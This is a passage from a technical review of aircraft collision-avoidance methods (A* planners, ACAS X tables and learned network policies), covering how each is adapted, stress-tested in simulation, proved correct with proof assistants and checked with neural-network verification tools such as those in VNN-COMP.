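| The aircraft turns more slowly | Edit the turn radius and step length, then retest paths and search times | Edit the transition model, recompute the table and repeat the simulations | Edit the simulator, train several new networks, choose one and test it |
| A new rule forbids descents below a set height | Remove those manoeuvres and check that paths still exist | Add a cost during table lookup, then repeat the simulations | Block the action outside the network or retrain, then repeat the simulations |
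| Pilots want fewer alerts | Raise the cost of leaving the route and retest | Raise the alert penalty, recompute and repeat the simulations | Raise the alert penalty, retrain and test the new network |

A planner is usually the easiest approach to edit, but a small edit can have wider effects. Doubling the turn radius in the emergency planner for the Cessna 182 would double its minimum step from about 1,600 to 3,200 ft. With longer steps, the planner might miss a gap it could have used before, so engineers would need to test more than the new turns.

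An optimised table takes longer to change, but the same model and penalties always produce the same table. Katz and colleagues note that once the designers have approved a new table, manufacturers only have to load it, whereas a TCAS update requires them to translate complex rules into code. Retraining a network is less predictable. Even if the designers change only one penalty, the new network may behave differently in encounters unrelated to the change, so they cannot assume that earlier test results still apply. All three approaches also need further work to produce the evidence that regulators require.

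These studies do not report person-hours, so we cannot tell which approach takes the least work overall. Holland and colleagues give the length of the ACAS X project but not the size of the team, and Cone and colleagues give computing time. The studies of A* planners report search times but not how long people spent choosing the weights. A useful comparison would have one team build a planner and a learned policy to the same standard, adapt both to a second aircraft, and record the hours.

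### Using a network to tune a geometric method

Reinforcement learning can also adjust a method that experts have already designed. *Determining Optimal Conflict Avoidance Manoeuvres At High Densities With Reinforcement Learning* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2020) starts with the Modified Voltage Potential (MVP), a formula for the smallest change in velocity that avoids a conflict. For example, if two drones are due to pass 20 m apart in 15 seconds but must stay 50 m apart, the ownship gains the missing 30 m by adding 2 m/s to its velocity, directed away from the intruder.

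MVP normally uses a fixed look-ahead time and a fixed type of manoeuvre, but no single setting suits every conflict in crowded airspace. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a network to choose a look-ahead time of up to 300 seconds and one of four combinations of speed, heading and altitude changes. The network's only inputs were the numbers of intruders ahead, behind, to the left and to the right. MVP then calculated the manoeuvre.

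Automating these two settings created new ones, the values in the reward. Ribeiro and colleagues compared three rewards, one of which subtracted 1,000 for a loss of separation and 1 for each conflict, and found the values by trial. They report that varying the manoeuvres improved safety in several dense traffic scenarios. Keeping the MVP formula limits what the network can do, but the network can still make unsafe choices. For example, a look-ahead time close to zero would make MVP ignore almost every conflict.

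In the 2022 study, the network controlled the drones directly. Overall, it was less effective than ordinary MVP at preventing losses of separation, but it reacted earlier to distant head-on traffic and to nearby drones that were not yet in conflict. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest using these patterns to write better rules for geometric methods. Experts could then check and edit the rules without relying on the network in flight.

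## Testing in simulation and proving planners correct

Any avoidance system needs evidence of how it behaves in encounters that nobody tried during design. Simulation can test a planner, an optimised table or a learned policy in the same way, because the simulator needs only the system's output. Proving a system correct depends more on which method it uses. Planners have one advantage because they output a complete path, which a short program can check before the aircraft flies it.

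### Where simulated encounters come from

An *encounter model* is a statistical description of how aircraft fly when they are close together. Katz and colleagues describe models built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Researchers fitted two *Bayesian networks*, which record how the probability of each variable depends on the others, to the encounters in those tracks. One network supplies the starting conditions and the other supplies the changes from each moment to the next. Aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, for example, so a model that drew altitude and speed independently would produce unrealistic traffic.

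When both aircraft are talking to controllers, the model generates their tracks together, because a controller's instructions tend to link them. For aircraft flying visually without a controller, it can generate each track separately and then combine them. New aircraft types such as air taxis have little or no radar history, so their models depend partly on expert judgement.

The choice of encounters can change the answer a great deal. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce FAA results that compare TCAS with a prototype of ACAS X on three sets:

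| Simulated encounters | NMACs per 10,000, TCAS | NMACs per 10,000, ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.96 million | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| 75.2 million | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

Every row compares the same two systems, but the benefit of ACAS X varies by a factor of three between rows. Running more simulations from one set would not show which row best represents real traffic.

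The radar-based models generate tracks, not flight plans, so anyone testing a planner that uses shared routes would also have to model how often aircraft leave the routes they have shared.

### What a run of successes can establish

Stroeve and Kroon's A* planner had no losses of well clear in 8,000 runs. If the true probability of failure in each run is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

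(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the bound 3/n comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 3. For 8,000 runs the bound is 0.0375%, so the results are compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in 2,700 runs. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a billion would take about 3 billion runs without a failure. One failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

The formula also assumes that each run is drawn independently from the traffic of interest, so Stroeve and Kroon's bound applies only to a mixture of their eight geometries under the random conditions they tested.

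At 0.053 seconds per run, this planner could complete 3 billion runs in about five years on one PC, or in less than two days on 1,000 similar processors. A harder problem than computing time is that all the runs would come from the same encounter model. If pilots occasionally do something that never appeared in nine months of radar data, the model may never generate it, or may give it the wrong probability.

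Flight tests are far too few to establish a low failure rate directly. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests. Even if these had been independent and all successful, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.1%. The team used the tests instead to correct the simulator and collect pilots' opinions. It then flew the system across the United States for nine months in ordinary operations, which led to changes in the traffic advisories and tracking software.

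### Making rare failures common

*Importance sampling* needs fewer runs because it generates dangerous encounters more often than they would occur, then corrects the estimate for this. Suppose the intruder turns sharply towards the ownship at the last moment in one encounter in a million, and 5% of these encounters end in an NMAC. The probability of this kind of NMAC is 5 in 100 million, so ordinary simulation would need a billion runs to produce about 50.

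The tester can instead make the sharp turn happen in one run in 100. That is 10,000 times its true rate, so each resulting NMAC counts as 1/10,000. In 100,000 runs, about 1,000 include the turn and about 50 end in an NMAC. The estimate is 50 × 0.0001 / 100,000, which is again 5 in 100 million.

The method works well only if the tester knows roughly where the failures are. If most NMACs come from a late descent and the altered model rarely generates one, the estimate will usually be too low. The *cross-entropy method* adjusts the model automatically. It runs a batch of encounters, keeps those that came closest to failure, fits a new distribution to them and repeats.

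### Searching for likely failures

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to look for failures one decision at a time. Lee and colleagues used a form of Monte Carlo tree search, but here the search controls the surrounding traffic and the avoidance system is the thing under test. Their test of an ACAS X prototype worked like this:

1. Draw the starting positions and speeds of two aircraft and keep them fixed.
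2. At each one-second step, choose a random seed for the simulator, which determines how each pilot tries to fly.
3. Run ACAS X and let the pilots follow any advisory after a delay.
4. At the end, add up the logarithms of the probabilities of the pilots' actions. If no NMAC occurred, subtract the distance by which the aircraft missed.
5. Use the score to decide which seeds to try next.

Subtracting the miss distance leads the search towards near-collisions, and the logarithms then favour the more likely ones. An NMAC that needs three manoeuvres, each with a 1% chance, scores −13.8, while one that needs two manoeuvres, each with a 10% chance, scores −4.6. Without the logarithms, the search might return only absurd cases, because a reckless enough intruder can defeat any system.

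The search found an NMAC from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft. Ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none. The 18% is not a risk estimate, because the search was designed to cause NMACs and the starting situations already made them likely. In several cases, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the advisory sounded but before the pilot responded, so the pilot then climbed towards the intruder from below.

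With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions (NMACs) from 25 of 100 starting situations. Some exposed a weakness in how ACAS X coordinates vertical directions, which it does between pairs of aircraft. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they pass above and below it. In these encounters, all three received conflicting messages, so they followed identical vertical instructions and gained no separation. The developers already knew of the problem, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were working on it.

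Lee and colleagues also ran TCAS and ACAS X side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 10 in which ACAS X had an NMAC and TCAS did not, and 22 with the opposite result. ACAS X tends to alert later. This avoids many needless alerts but sometimes leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast, a tradeoff that a comparison of average risk would not reveal.

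The simulator assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always responded after a fixed delay, so the search could not find failures caused by sensor noise or by a pilot who ignored an advisory. Finding no NMAC does not prove that none exists, because the search may have missed one.

The same approach can test planning software. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* applied it to a program that turns waypoints into the lines and arcs that an airliner will fly. A failure meant that the stated length of an arc differed by more than 10 ft from the length implied by its angle and radius. Each method had 5,000 attempts:

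| Method | Failures found |
|---|---|
| Routes from the navigation database | 0 |
| Random simulation | 5 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 |

The last figure greatly overstates the number of separate faults, because once the search finds a failure, it keeps producing variations on it. Many cases came from two identical waypoints in a row, which is unlikely in a real flight plan. But the search also found failures with waypoints that were close together but not identical. In one case, two waypoints about 486 ft apart produced an arc that ran about 3 nautical miles past its intended end. The developers usually tested the planner on routes from the database, which would not be expected to include such a pair.

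### Proving the algorithm and its code

Engineers who call a planner "proved correct" may mean that its algorithm is correct, that its code implements the algorithm, or that a particular path meets its constraints, and none of these implies the others.

The most familiar proofs are about the algorithm, such as the earlier argument that A* returns the lowest-cost path. But written proofs can contain mistakes. The gap in the original proof for RRT* lasted about eight years before Solovey and colleagues pointed it out. A *proof assistant* is software that reduces this risk by checking every logical step.

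Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026), in *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans*, used the proof assistant Lean to prove that any path A* returns exists in the graph, that A* returns a path whenever one exists, and that the path has the lowest cost if the heuristic is admissible. They know of no earlier fully machine-checked proof of A*.

Their proof assumes a finite graph whose costs are whole numbers. For it to apply, an aircraft planner would have to round its risk costs to whole numbers and limit flight time. Without that limit, if time is part of each state and the aircraft can circle forever, the graph is infinite, and a search would never stop if no path existed.

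A planner's code can depart from the standard algorithm without anyone making an obvious mistake. In *One-Shot Strategically Deconflicted Route and Operational Volume Generation for Urban Air Mobility*, Thompson, Xu and Wei chose A* partly for its guaranteed optimality, but then gave up that guarantee by multiplying the heuristic by between 1.1 and 1.5 to speed up the search. One version also adds a term for the probability of meeting other traffic, so even the looser bound for weighted A* need not hold, though the planner may still produce good routes.

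In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) closed much of this gap by writing both the planner and its proofs in Lean, so the theorems refer to the same functions that the computer runs. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote a heuristic for each type of problem and a proof that the heuristic never overestimates. Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model.

Proving that a heuristic never overestimates sounds difficult, because the remaining cost depends on every possible path. Two local conditions are enough:

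- h is zero at the goal.
- No step from s to s′ reduces h by more than the step costs, so h(s) ≤ cost + h(s′).

Along any path to the goal, h must fall from its starting value to zero, and each step can lower it by no more than that step's cost. The path must therefore cost at least the starting value of h. Stroeve and Kroon's straight-line heuristic meets both conditions because each step costs at least 1 and brings the goal at most one step closer.

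The language model produced a valid heuristic and proof for each of the 13 types of problem in the study, averaging about 70 minutes and $17 per type. The resulting planner solved 348 of 1,170 test problems within five minutes each, compared with 272 for a leading planner without such proofs, so proving the heuristics valid didn't require a slow or weak search.

The problems were tasks such as running a lift or scheduling satellite observations, and none involved aircraft. Every action had a fixed outcome and the same cost, so the system would need extending before it could handle even A*'s risk costs. Some parts must also be trusted without proof, including Lean's compiler and the program that reads in the problem. Pereira and colleagues add that the guarantees apply to the model of the problem, so an inaccurate model can still lead to an unsafe plan.

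### Checking one path

A separate program can check a path regardless of how the planner found it. For an 18-step path and two intruders, it needs only to compare 36 pairs of short tracks and check the path against the terrain and the aircraft's turn and climb limits.

If both aircraft fly straight at constant speed during a step, the check is exact. Let r be the intruder's position relative to the ownship at the start of the step, v its relative velocity and T the length of the step. The aircraft are closest at

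t* = −(r · v) / |v|²

or at whichever end of the step is nearer if t* falls outside the range from 0 to T. Their distance at that moment is |r + v t*|.

Checking the distance between aircraft only at the start and end of each time step can miss a near-collision. Suppose an intruder is 600 m ahead and 100 m to the side, and both aircraft fly at 120 knots in opposite directions. They are 608 m apart at the start of a 10-second step and 642 m apart at the end. But after 4.9 seconds they pass 100 m apart, which is inside the 500 ft limit for an NMAC.

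Proving that a planner always finds a valid path is much harder, because the proof has to cover every starting situation, including those where no valid path exists. Usually the most that can be proved is that the planner finds a path whenever its graph contains one, and the graph may leave out a manoeuvre that would have worked. A path checker can prevent the planner's mistakes from putting the aircraft on a bad path, as long as the checker is correct and the aircraft has something else to fly when a path is rejected.

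Checking that a path is the best available also takes more than checking that it is valid. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, modified A* to write a certificate along with its plan. The certificate contains a statement about states and the costs of reaching them, with proofs of three facts:

1. The statement is true of the start, at a cost of zero.
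2. If it is true before an action, it is true afterwards.
3. It is false for any goal state reached at less than the claimed lowest cost.

A lower-bound certificate shows that no sequence of actions can reach the goal at a cost below a stated bound, and an independent program can check it without repeating the search. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning* proves that a completed A* run yields a valid certificate. The proof is machine-checked, and AI models wrote most of it.

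Certificates of this kind can also show that no plan exists. For a gliding aircraft, this could show whether a runway is unreachable by any path in the graph or the search just needs more time. A crew with seconds to choose a landing site would benefit only if the search and the certificate were both fast enough.

### Proofs about avoidance manoeuvres

NASA's DAIDALUS, a detect-and-avoid program for drones, calculates which headings, speeds and vertical rates would lead to a loss of well clear within a set time. NASA researchers used the PVS proof assistant to prove that its core algorithms are correct if the intruder keeps its present velocity. They then compared the working software with the proved algorithms on test cases, which is weaker evidence than a proof of the code itself.

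ICAROUS, also from NASA, combines DAIDALUS with other functions, such as keeping a drone inside a permitted area and planning routes around obstacles. A proof about one of these functions does not show that they work safely together. For example, the traffic function might call for a turn that takes the drone out of its permitted area.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues studied ACAS X with a *hybrid-systems* proof, which combines continuous motion with discrete events such as a new advisory. They derived conditions under which an advisory is safe and proved them correct with a theorem prover. They then compared these conditions with an ACAS X prototype's advisories and found cases where the two did not match.

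For example, suppose both aircraft are level at the same height and the ownship receives a climb advisory. With the pilot response that TCAS assumes, the ownship is 100 ft higher after 10.6 seconds, so the advisory prevents an NMAC if at least that much time remains before the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally. With 12 seconds left, the advisory is safe. But if the intruder also climbs, at 500 ft/min, the separation after 12 seconds is 36 ft. The first result is still correct, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the intruder stays level.

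Lee and colleagues note that exhaustive methods are difficult to apply to large systems, so researchers often simplify the model or examine only part of the system. Turns are harder to analyse than straight flight because their geometry is more complicated. *Envelopes and Waves* (2022) addresses horizontal turns by several vehicles when the exact turn is not known in advance. Neural networks need other proof techniques because their behaviour comes from thousands of numerical weights.

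### What remains unproved for a planner

A search can be proven to finish and still finish too late. LeanPlan stops after a set number of iterations, by default 2⁶², and has no limit in seconds. Pereira and colleagues prove that a search over N states finishes if it is allowed more than N(N + 1) + 1 iterations. For the 3.3 million states of the gliding Cessna's smaller graph, that is about 11 trillion iterations, or four months at a million per second. An actual search would normally need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Engineers would still need a worst-case time for the particular processor, and a proof that a path exists and that the search finds it within that time.

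Wrong predictions are a more basic limit. Every path proof described above depends on where the intruder will be, so a correctly checked path can still be dangerous if the intruder leaves its predicted track. The planner can allow for this by avoiding a wider area, but the area grows quickly. If an intruder flying at 120 knots turns at 3° per second instead of continuing straight, it is 1.4 km from its predicted position after 30 seconds and 4.4 km after 60. The one-nautical-mile allowance in Tekaslan and colleagues' planner would cover this turn for only about 35 seconds.

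A planner that avoided every position the intruder could reach would have a much stronger guarantee. But in busy airspace it might find no path, because the areas that several aircraft could reach would soon overlap. Designers therefore must choose which intruder manoeuvres the guarantee covers, much as the builders of an encounter model choose how likely each manoeuvre is.

Replanning shortens how long each prediction has to hold, but engineers then have to prove that whenever the intruder leaves its predicted track, the ownship still has a safe path from wherever the previous plan has taken it. A plan can pass every check and still bring the ownship to a point where one unexpected turn by the intruder leaves it without a safe path.

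## Proving properties of trained networks

A trained network is a fixed sequence of simple calculations, so it is possible to prove something about its output for every input in a region, including inputs that no simulation has tried. The statement to prove has this form:

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

Here f is the network, X is a region of inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. X might contain every state with an intruder close and straight ahead, and Y every output that leads to a turn. A verification tool tries to prove the statement or find a *counterexample*, an input in X whose output is outside Y. If it does neither before its time runs out, the statement remains undecided.

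### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist of *ReLU* neurons, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Suppose x is the intruder's distance in kilometres to the right of the ownship's track, with negative numbers for the left. A tiny network has two hidden neurons and one output, a danger score y:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = 2 − h₁ − h₂

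The system alerts if y is above 0.5. We want to prove that it alerts for every x between −1 and 1. Testing can't do this, because there are infinitely many values of x.

*Interval bounds* follow the whole range through the network at once:

1. x is between −1 and 1, so h₁ is between 0 and 1.
2. −x is also between −1 and 1, so h₂ is between 0 and 1.
3. y is therefore between 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 − 0 = 2.

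The lower bound of 0 is below 0.5, so the proof fails. But y can never be 0, because h₁ is 1 only when x is 1, and h₂ is 1 only when x is −1. The true minimum is 1. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent, although they share an input. In a deeper network, each layer starts with ranges that are already too wide, so the error tends to grow.

Splitting the region fixes this. If x is between −1 and 0, then h₁ is exactly 0 and h₂ is between 0 and 1, so y is at least 1. The other half gives the same result, so the property holds over the whole region.

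Verification tools automate this with *branch and bound*, splitting any box they cannot decide and trying again on the pieces. They also test individual points. If the alert threshold were 1.2, splitting would never produce a proof, but running the network once at x = 1 would give a score of 1 and disprove the property.

Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is never above the straight line (1 + x)/2, and h₂ is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and shows that h₁ + h₂ is at most 1, so we can prove that y is at least 1 without splitting. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CROWN, a widely used method, as this kind of step from intervals to linear functions.

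Li and colleagues' method uses splitting to bound a probability when the inputs are noisy. Suppose the threshold is 1.2, so the network alerts only within 0.8 km of the track, and x has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 km. A tool might prove that the network always alerts within 0.75 km, where x falls with a probability of 86.6%, and never alerts beyond 0.85 km, where x falls with a probability of 8.9%. The chance of an alert is then between 86.6% and 91.1%. Further splitting narrows the range. They place the splits near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, and report that the method is up to ten times faster than basic branch and bound. They tested it on ACAS Xu networks and a rocket lander's controller.

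### The ACAS Xu benchmark

Most research on verifying networks has used the same aviation example, a set of 45 networks that copy an early ACAS Xu table. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The five inputs are the intruder's range, bearing and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest score.

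Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and others introduced the tool Reluplex in 2017 and applied it to ten properties of these networks. Reluplex can split on whether a neuron is active or zero, instead of splitting the inputs. Once every neuron's status is fixed, the network is a linear function and standard methods give an exact answer. With 300 neurons there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, so Reluplex first works with the linear parts and splits on a neuron only when it has to. Even so, Christensen and colleagues note that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network.

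One of the ten properties requires that the network not rate "clear of conflict" as the best advisory when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. Another requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. Violating this second requirement might cause an unnecessary turn, which is a fault but not a collision.

The benchmark checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three of seven tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The tools proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. In *The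 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the same split from three of thirteen tools. One of these, PyRAT, took about two seconds or less on each of the first 28 problems.

After each retraining, engineers could therefore repeat all 186 checks in less than six hours. This partly addresses the worry that retraining makes earlier test results unreliable, but the checks cover only the ten properties.

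Another of the three tools, Vibecheck, came second overall in 2026 and gave no wrong answers in the main competition. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

The 2026 competition also included 50 new problems about whether ACAS Xu networks are *monotonic*, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input increases. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50, which shows that a network that otherwise works well may lack a sensible-sounding property. The counterexamples do not show that the networks are dangerous, because the best advisory can reasonably change back and forth as an intruder's bearing changes.

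### Why the benchmark is small

Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, while the largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has about 10,000 times as many. The last column gives the number of problems solved by the tool that solved the most:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
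| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The result for VGG16 looks better than the one for TinyImageNet, but a network's size is only part of what makes a proof difficult. Each VGG16 problem covers slight changes to a single photograph, in some cases to a single pixel, whereas an ACAS Xu property can cover a wide range of distances, angles and speeds. Proving that VGG16 recognises every possible picture of a dog would be a different kind of problem, partly because nobody can define exactly which inputs are pictures of dogs.

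The number of inputs may affect how hard an avoidance network is to verify more than the number of parameters does. The PPO policy for air traffic control described earlier has fewer parameters than an ACAS Xu network, but the collision avoidance network that Cone and colleagues trained takes 25 inputs. Halving the range of every input once gives 32 boxes for ACAS Xu and about 34 million for that network. A tool can instead split on neurons, or split only the inputs that matter most, but these methods are less simple than splitting every input.

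### Errors in the tools and in the arithmetic

Verification tools are also software and can give wrong answers. On the ACAS Xu problems in 2026, three tools gave a total of 50 incorrect results. One tool gave 46 of them, and its developer traced the errors to a bug introduced late that corrupted its counterexamples. Another of the three, nnenum, had solved all 186 problems the year before. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in both years, gave one incorrect answer in 2026, on a set of problems designed to contain hard-to-find counterexamples.

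Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. Checking a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder, so the competition's organisers rely partly on disagreements between tools to expose mistakes. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, like the certificates for A* plans. Until then, agreement between several tools built in different ways is better evidence than one tool's result.

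Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Such cases lie very close to the boundary between satisfying and violating the property, so engineers can reduce the risk by proving a slightly stronger property, for example that the chosen advisory beats every other by more than the largest possible rounding error.

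### From one correct output to a safe encounter

Each of these proofs covers only one decision. An encounter contains dozens of decisions, each of which changes the inputs to the next, and a series of acceptable decisions can still fail to avoid the intruder. For example, if the intruder is straight ahead, a left turn and a right turn may both satisfy the property. A network that alternated between them every second would also satisfy it, but the aircraft would keep flying almost straight toward the intruder.

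A network may violate a property only in states the aircraft never reaches, because the network's earlier advisories steer it away from them. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) concludes that classical network verification is not enough for policies, because correctness depends on how the policy and its environment interact over time.

*Closed-loop reachability* deals with this by following every possible state through repeated decisions:

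1. Start with a set of states, such as a range of positions and speeds.
2. Find every advisory that the network could give somewhere in the set.
3. For each of these advisories, calculate every state that the aircraft could be in one second later.
4. Combine the results into a new set and check whether it includes a near mid-air collision.
5. Repeat until the encounter ends.

For example, a simple policy might advise a climb whenever the ownship is 150 ft or less above the intruder, and otherwise do nothing. The ownship climbs at 25 ft a second, and the intruder can climb or descend at up to 10 ft a second. The ownship starts between 110 and 200 ft above the intruder.

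In the lower part of this range, from 110 to 150 ft, the policy advises a climb, so the gap grows by 15 to 35 ft and ends between 125 and 185 ft. In the upper part there is no advisory, and the gap ends between 140 and 210 ft. The calculation continues in the same way:

| Time | Possible height above the intruder |
|---|---|
| Start | 110–200 ft |
| 1 second | 125–210 ft |
| 2 seconds | 140–220 ft |
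| 3 seconds | 140–230 ft |

From then on, the lower limit stays at 140 ft. An NMAC requires a vertical gap of 100 ft or less, so the policy is safe from every starting height in the range, no matter how long the encounter lasts or how the intruder varies its climb within the limit.

Real systems are much harder to analyse. ACAS Xu selects one of five advisories each second, so a verifier that tracked every sequence separately could have to check 5⁶⁰, or about 10⁴², sequences for one minute of flight. It therefore has to merge sets of states, and the merged sets include some states that the aircraft could not reach. As with interval bounds, the error can grow at every step until the calculation shows a collision that would never happen.

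*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) explains that an exact calculation is possible in principle but often takes too long, so researchers usually use methods that are *sound* (they never pass an unsafe system) but not *complete* (they may fail to prove that a safe system is safe).

### Closed-loop results for compressed ACAS Xu networks

Closed-loop studies have reached opposite conclusions about different networks. According to Christensen and colleagues, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved avoidance properties for HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Both are open-source systems based on early ACAS X prototypes. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran found counterexamples for the 45 networks in the competition benchmark.

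Bak and Tran first *quantised* the state, rounding it to the nearest point on a grid before giving it to the network. Every state in a grid cell then leads to the same advisory, so they could run the network once per cell instead of bounding its output. They then worked backwards from collisions to find which cells could lead to one. The quantised system would be safe if none of these cells could be reached from a permitted starting state. When the proof failed, they made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original network, without rounding, also led to a collision.

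The analysis assumed that the sensors were perfect, the ownship followed each advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight. These assumptions favoured the network, so sensor noise or a slow pilot cannot explain the collisions.

In part of one counterexample, a faster intruder approaches from behind on a similar heading. The network keeps advising a weak right turn while the distance falls from about 4,200 to 2,300 ft. It then changes to a strong right turn, with 7 seconds left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Two seconds later the intruder is less than 1,800 ft away.

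This encounter also helps explain how both studies can be right. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 ft per second (118 knots). Here the intruder flies on almost the same heading as the ownship and gains on it by more than 200 ft per second, which could not happen if their speeds were equal. A proof for HCAS therefore doesn't cover this encounter.

The counterexamples are also compatible with good results in simulation. Julian and colleagues' compressed networks had about as many NMACs as the table over 10 million random encounters. The average can stay low even if a few specific geometries always end in a collision. Since these networks copy an early prototype, the counterexamples do not show that the later ACAS Xu standard has the same weakness.

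### Safety Nets

Proofs about selected properties leave open whether a network has copied the rest of the table correctly. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), avoid this question with a combination they call a *Safety Net*:

1. Train networks on every point of the table's grid.
2. Run them at every point and compare the advisory with the table's.
3. Store the table's advisory wherever the two differ.
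4. In flight, round the state to the nearest grid point. Use the stored advisory if there is one, and the network otherwise.

The grid contains every input the networks will ever receive, so they do not need to generalise to new data. The researchers therefore trained and tested them on the same points, which would normally be a serious mistake.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
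| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where network and table agree | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections (approximate) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Total memory | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

With the corrections, each system gives the table's advisory at every grid point. A system with a worse network would need more corrections but would be just as accurate. In VCAS, the corrections already take up 221 of the system's 223 MiB, although the researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB.

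The guarantee is less informative for states between grid points. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, or one every 9° if they are evenly spaced, so rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5°. At a range of 10,000 ft, that is almost 800 ft sideways, more than the horizontal limit for an NMAC. The countdown has no values between 40 and 60 seconds, so the system treats 51 seconds as 60. The output is still predictable, because it always matches the table at the nearest point, but the best advisory for the actual state may be different. Interpolating between the table's values at surrounding points can also give a different advisory.

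An earlier Safety Net, which Mathieu Damour and others published in 2021, did cover the space between points. They divided the inputs into boxes and used verification tools to check that every advisory the network could give within each box was consistent with the table. Where the check failed, they stored the table's entries. This guarantee is stronger, but it covered only one countdown value and one speed for each aircraft, and even that required 304,000 boxes.

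DLR's networks are also limited in practice because they learned only which advisory is best, not the value of each one. ACAS X needs those values to handle noisy sensors and apply its online costs.

A Safety Net that agrees exactly with the table also reproduces any mistakes caused by a wrong model of the intruder or too high an alert penalty. HCAS and VCAS are much simpler than the real systems. Christensen and colleagues estimate that, at a similar spacing, ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion states for each combination that HCAS covers with 53,792, so a full-scale Safety Net would be much larger.

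### Policies without a table

The ACAS Xu networks, HCAS and VCAS are all trained to imitate tables. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such table, so engineers can't build a Safety Net for it.

They can still prove properties that they write themselves. A single-decision property might require the policy never to turn towards an intruder within a certain distance. Cofer's analysis of a Boeing avoidance network, described earlier, covered this kind of behaviour. The tools for ACAS Xu would work on a ReLU policy of similar size, since they depend on the network's structure, not on how it was trained.

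A closed-loop property is closer to what matters, but harder to state. "No NMAC from any starting state" is false for every policy because some encounters begin too late for any manoeuvre to help, so engineers first have to work out which starting states leave enough time to avoid one. Dynamic programming can do this for a small model, but a larger model can have too many states, which is the problem reinforcement learning was meant to avoid.

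One set of 80 problems in the 2026 competition concerned a learned controller with no reference table. It flies a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, modelled in two dimensions. The network has six inputs and 275 parameters, and it combines the controller with a model of the drone's motion and a *Lyapunov function*. This function acts like a measure of energy, and if it always falls, the drone settles into stable flight. Two tools solved all 80 problems, and no other tool solved more than nine.

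A second set covered standard control tasks with two to six state variables, using networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The tools had to determine whether a system that starts in a safe region always stays there, as the ownship did in the height example. Three tools solved all 12 problems.

These systems are smaller than an ACAS Xu network, and their developers trained them with verification in mind. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* also makes verification part of training. It looks for policies that provably reach a goal while avoiding obstacles, but reports that this remains difficult when there are many obstacles. In air traffic, the obstacles also move and make their own decisions. If every aircraft uses the same learned policy, as in Badea and colleagues' study, the proof has to cover all of them at once.

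Boeing's avoidance system presents a different difficulty because it runs its network 380 times to produce one flight plan. A proof covering every possible plan would have to account for the effects of all 380 decisions, and the bounds would probably loosen at each step. Checking one finished plan is far easier because the path checker described earlier can test it like any other path.

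## Run-time safeguards and certification rules

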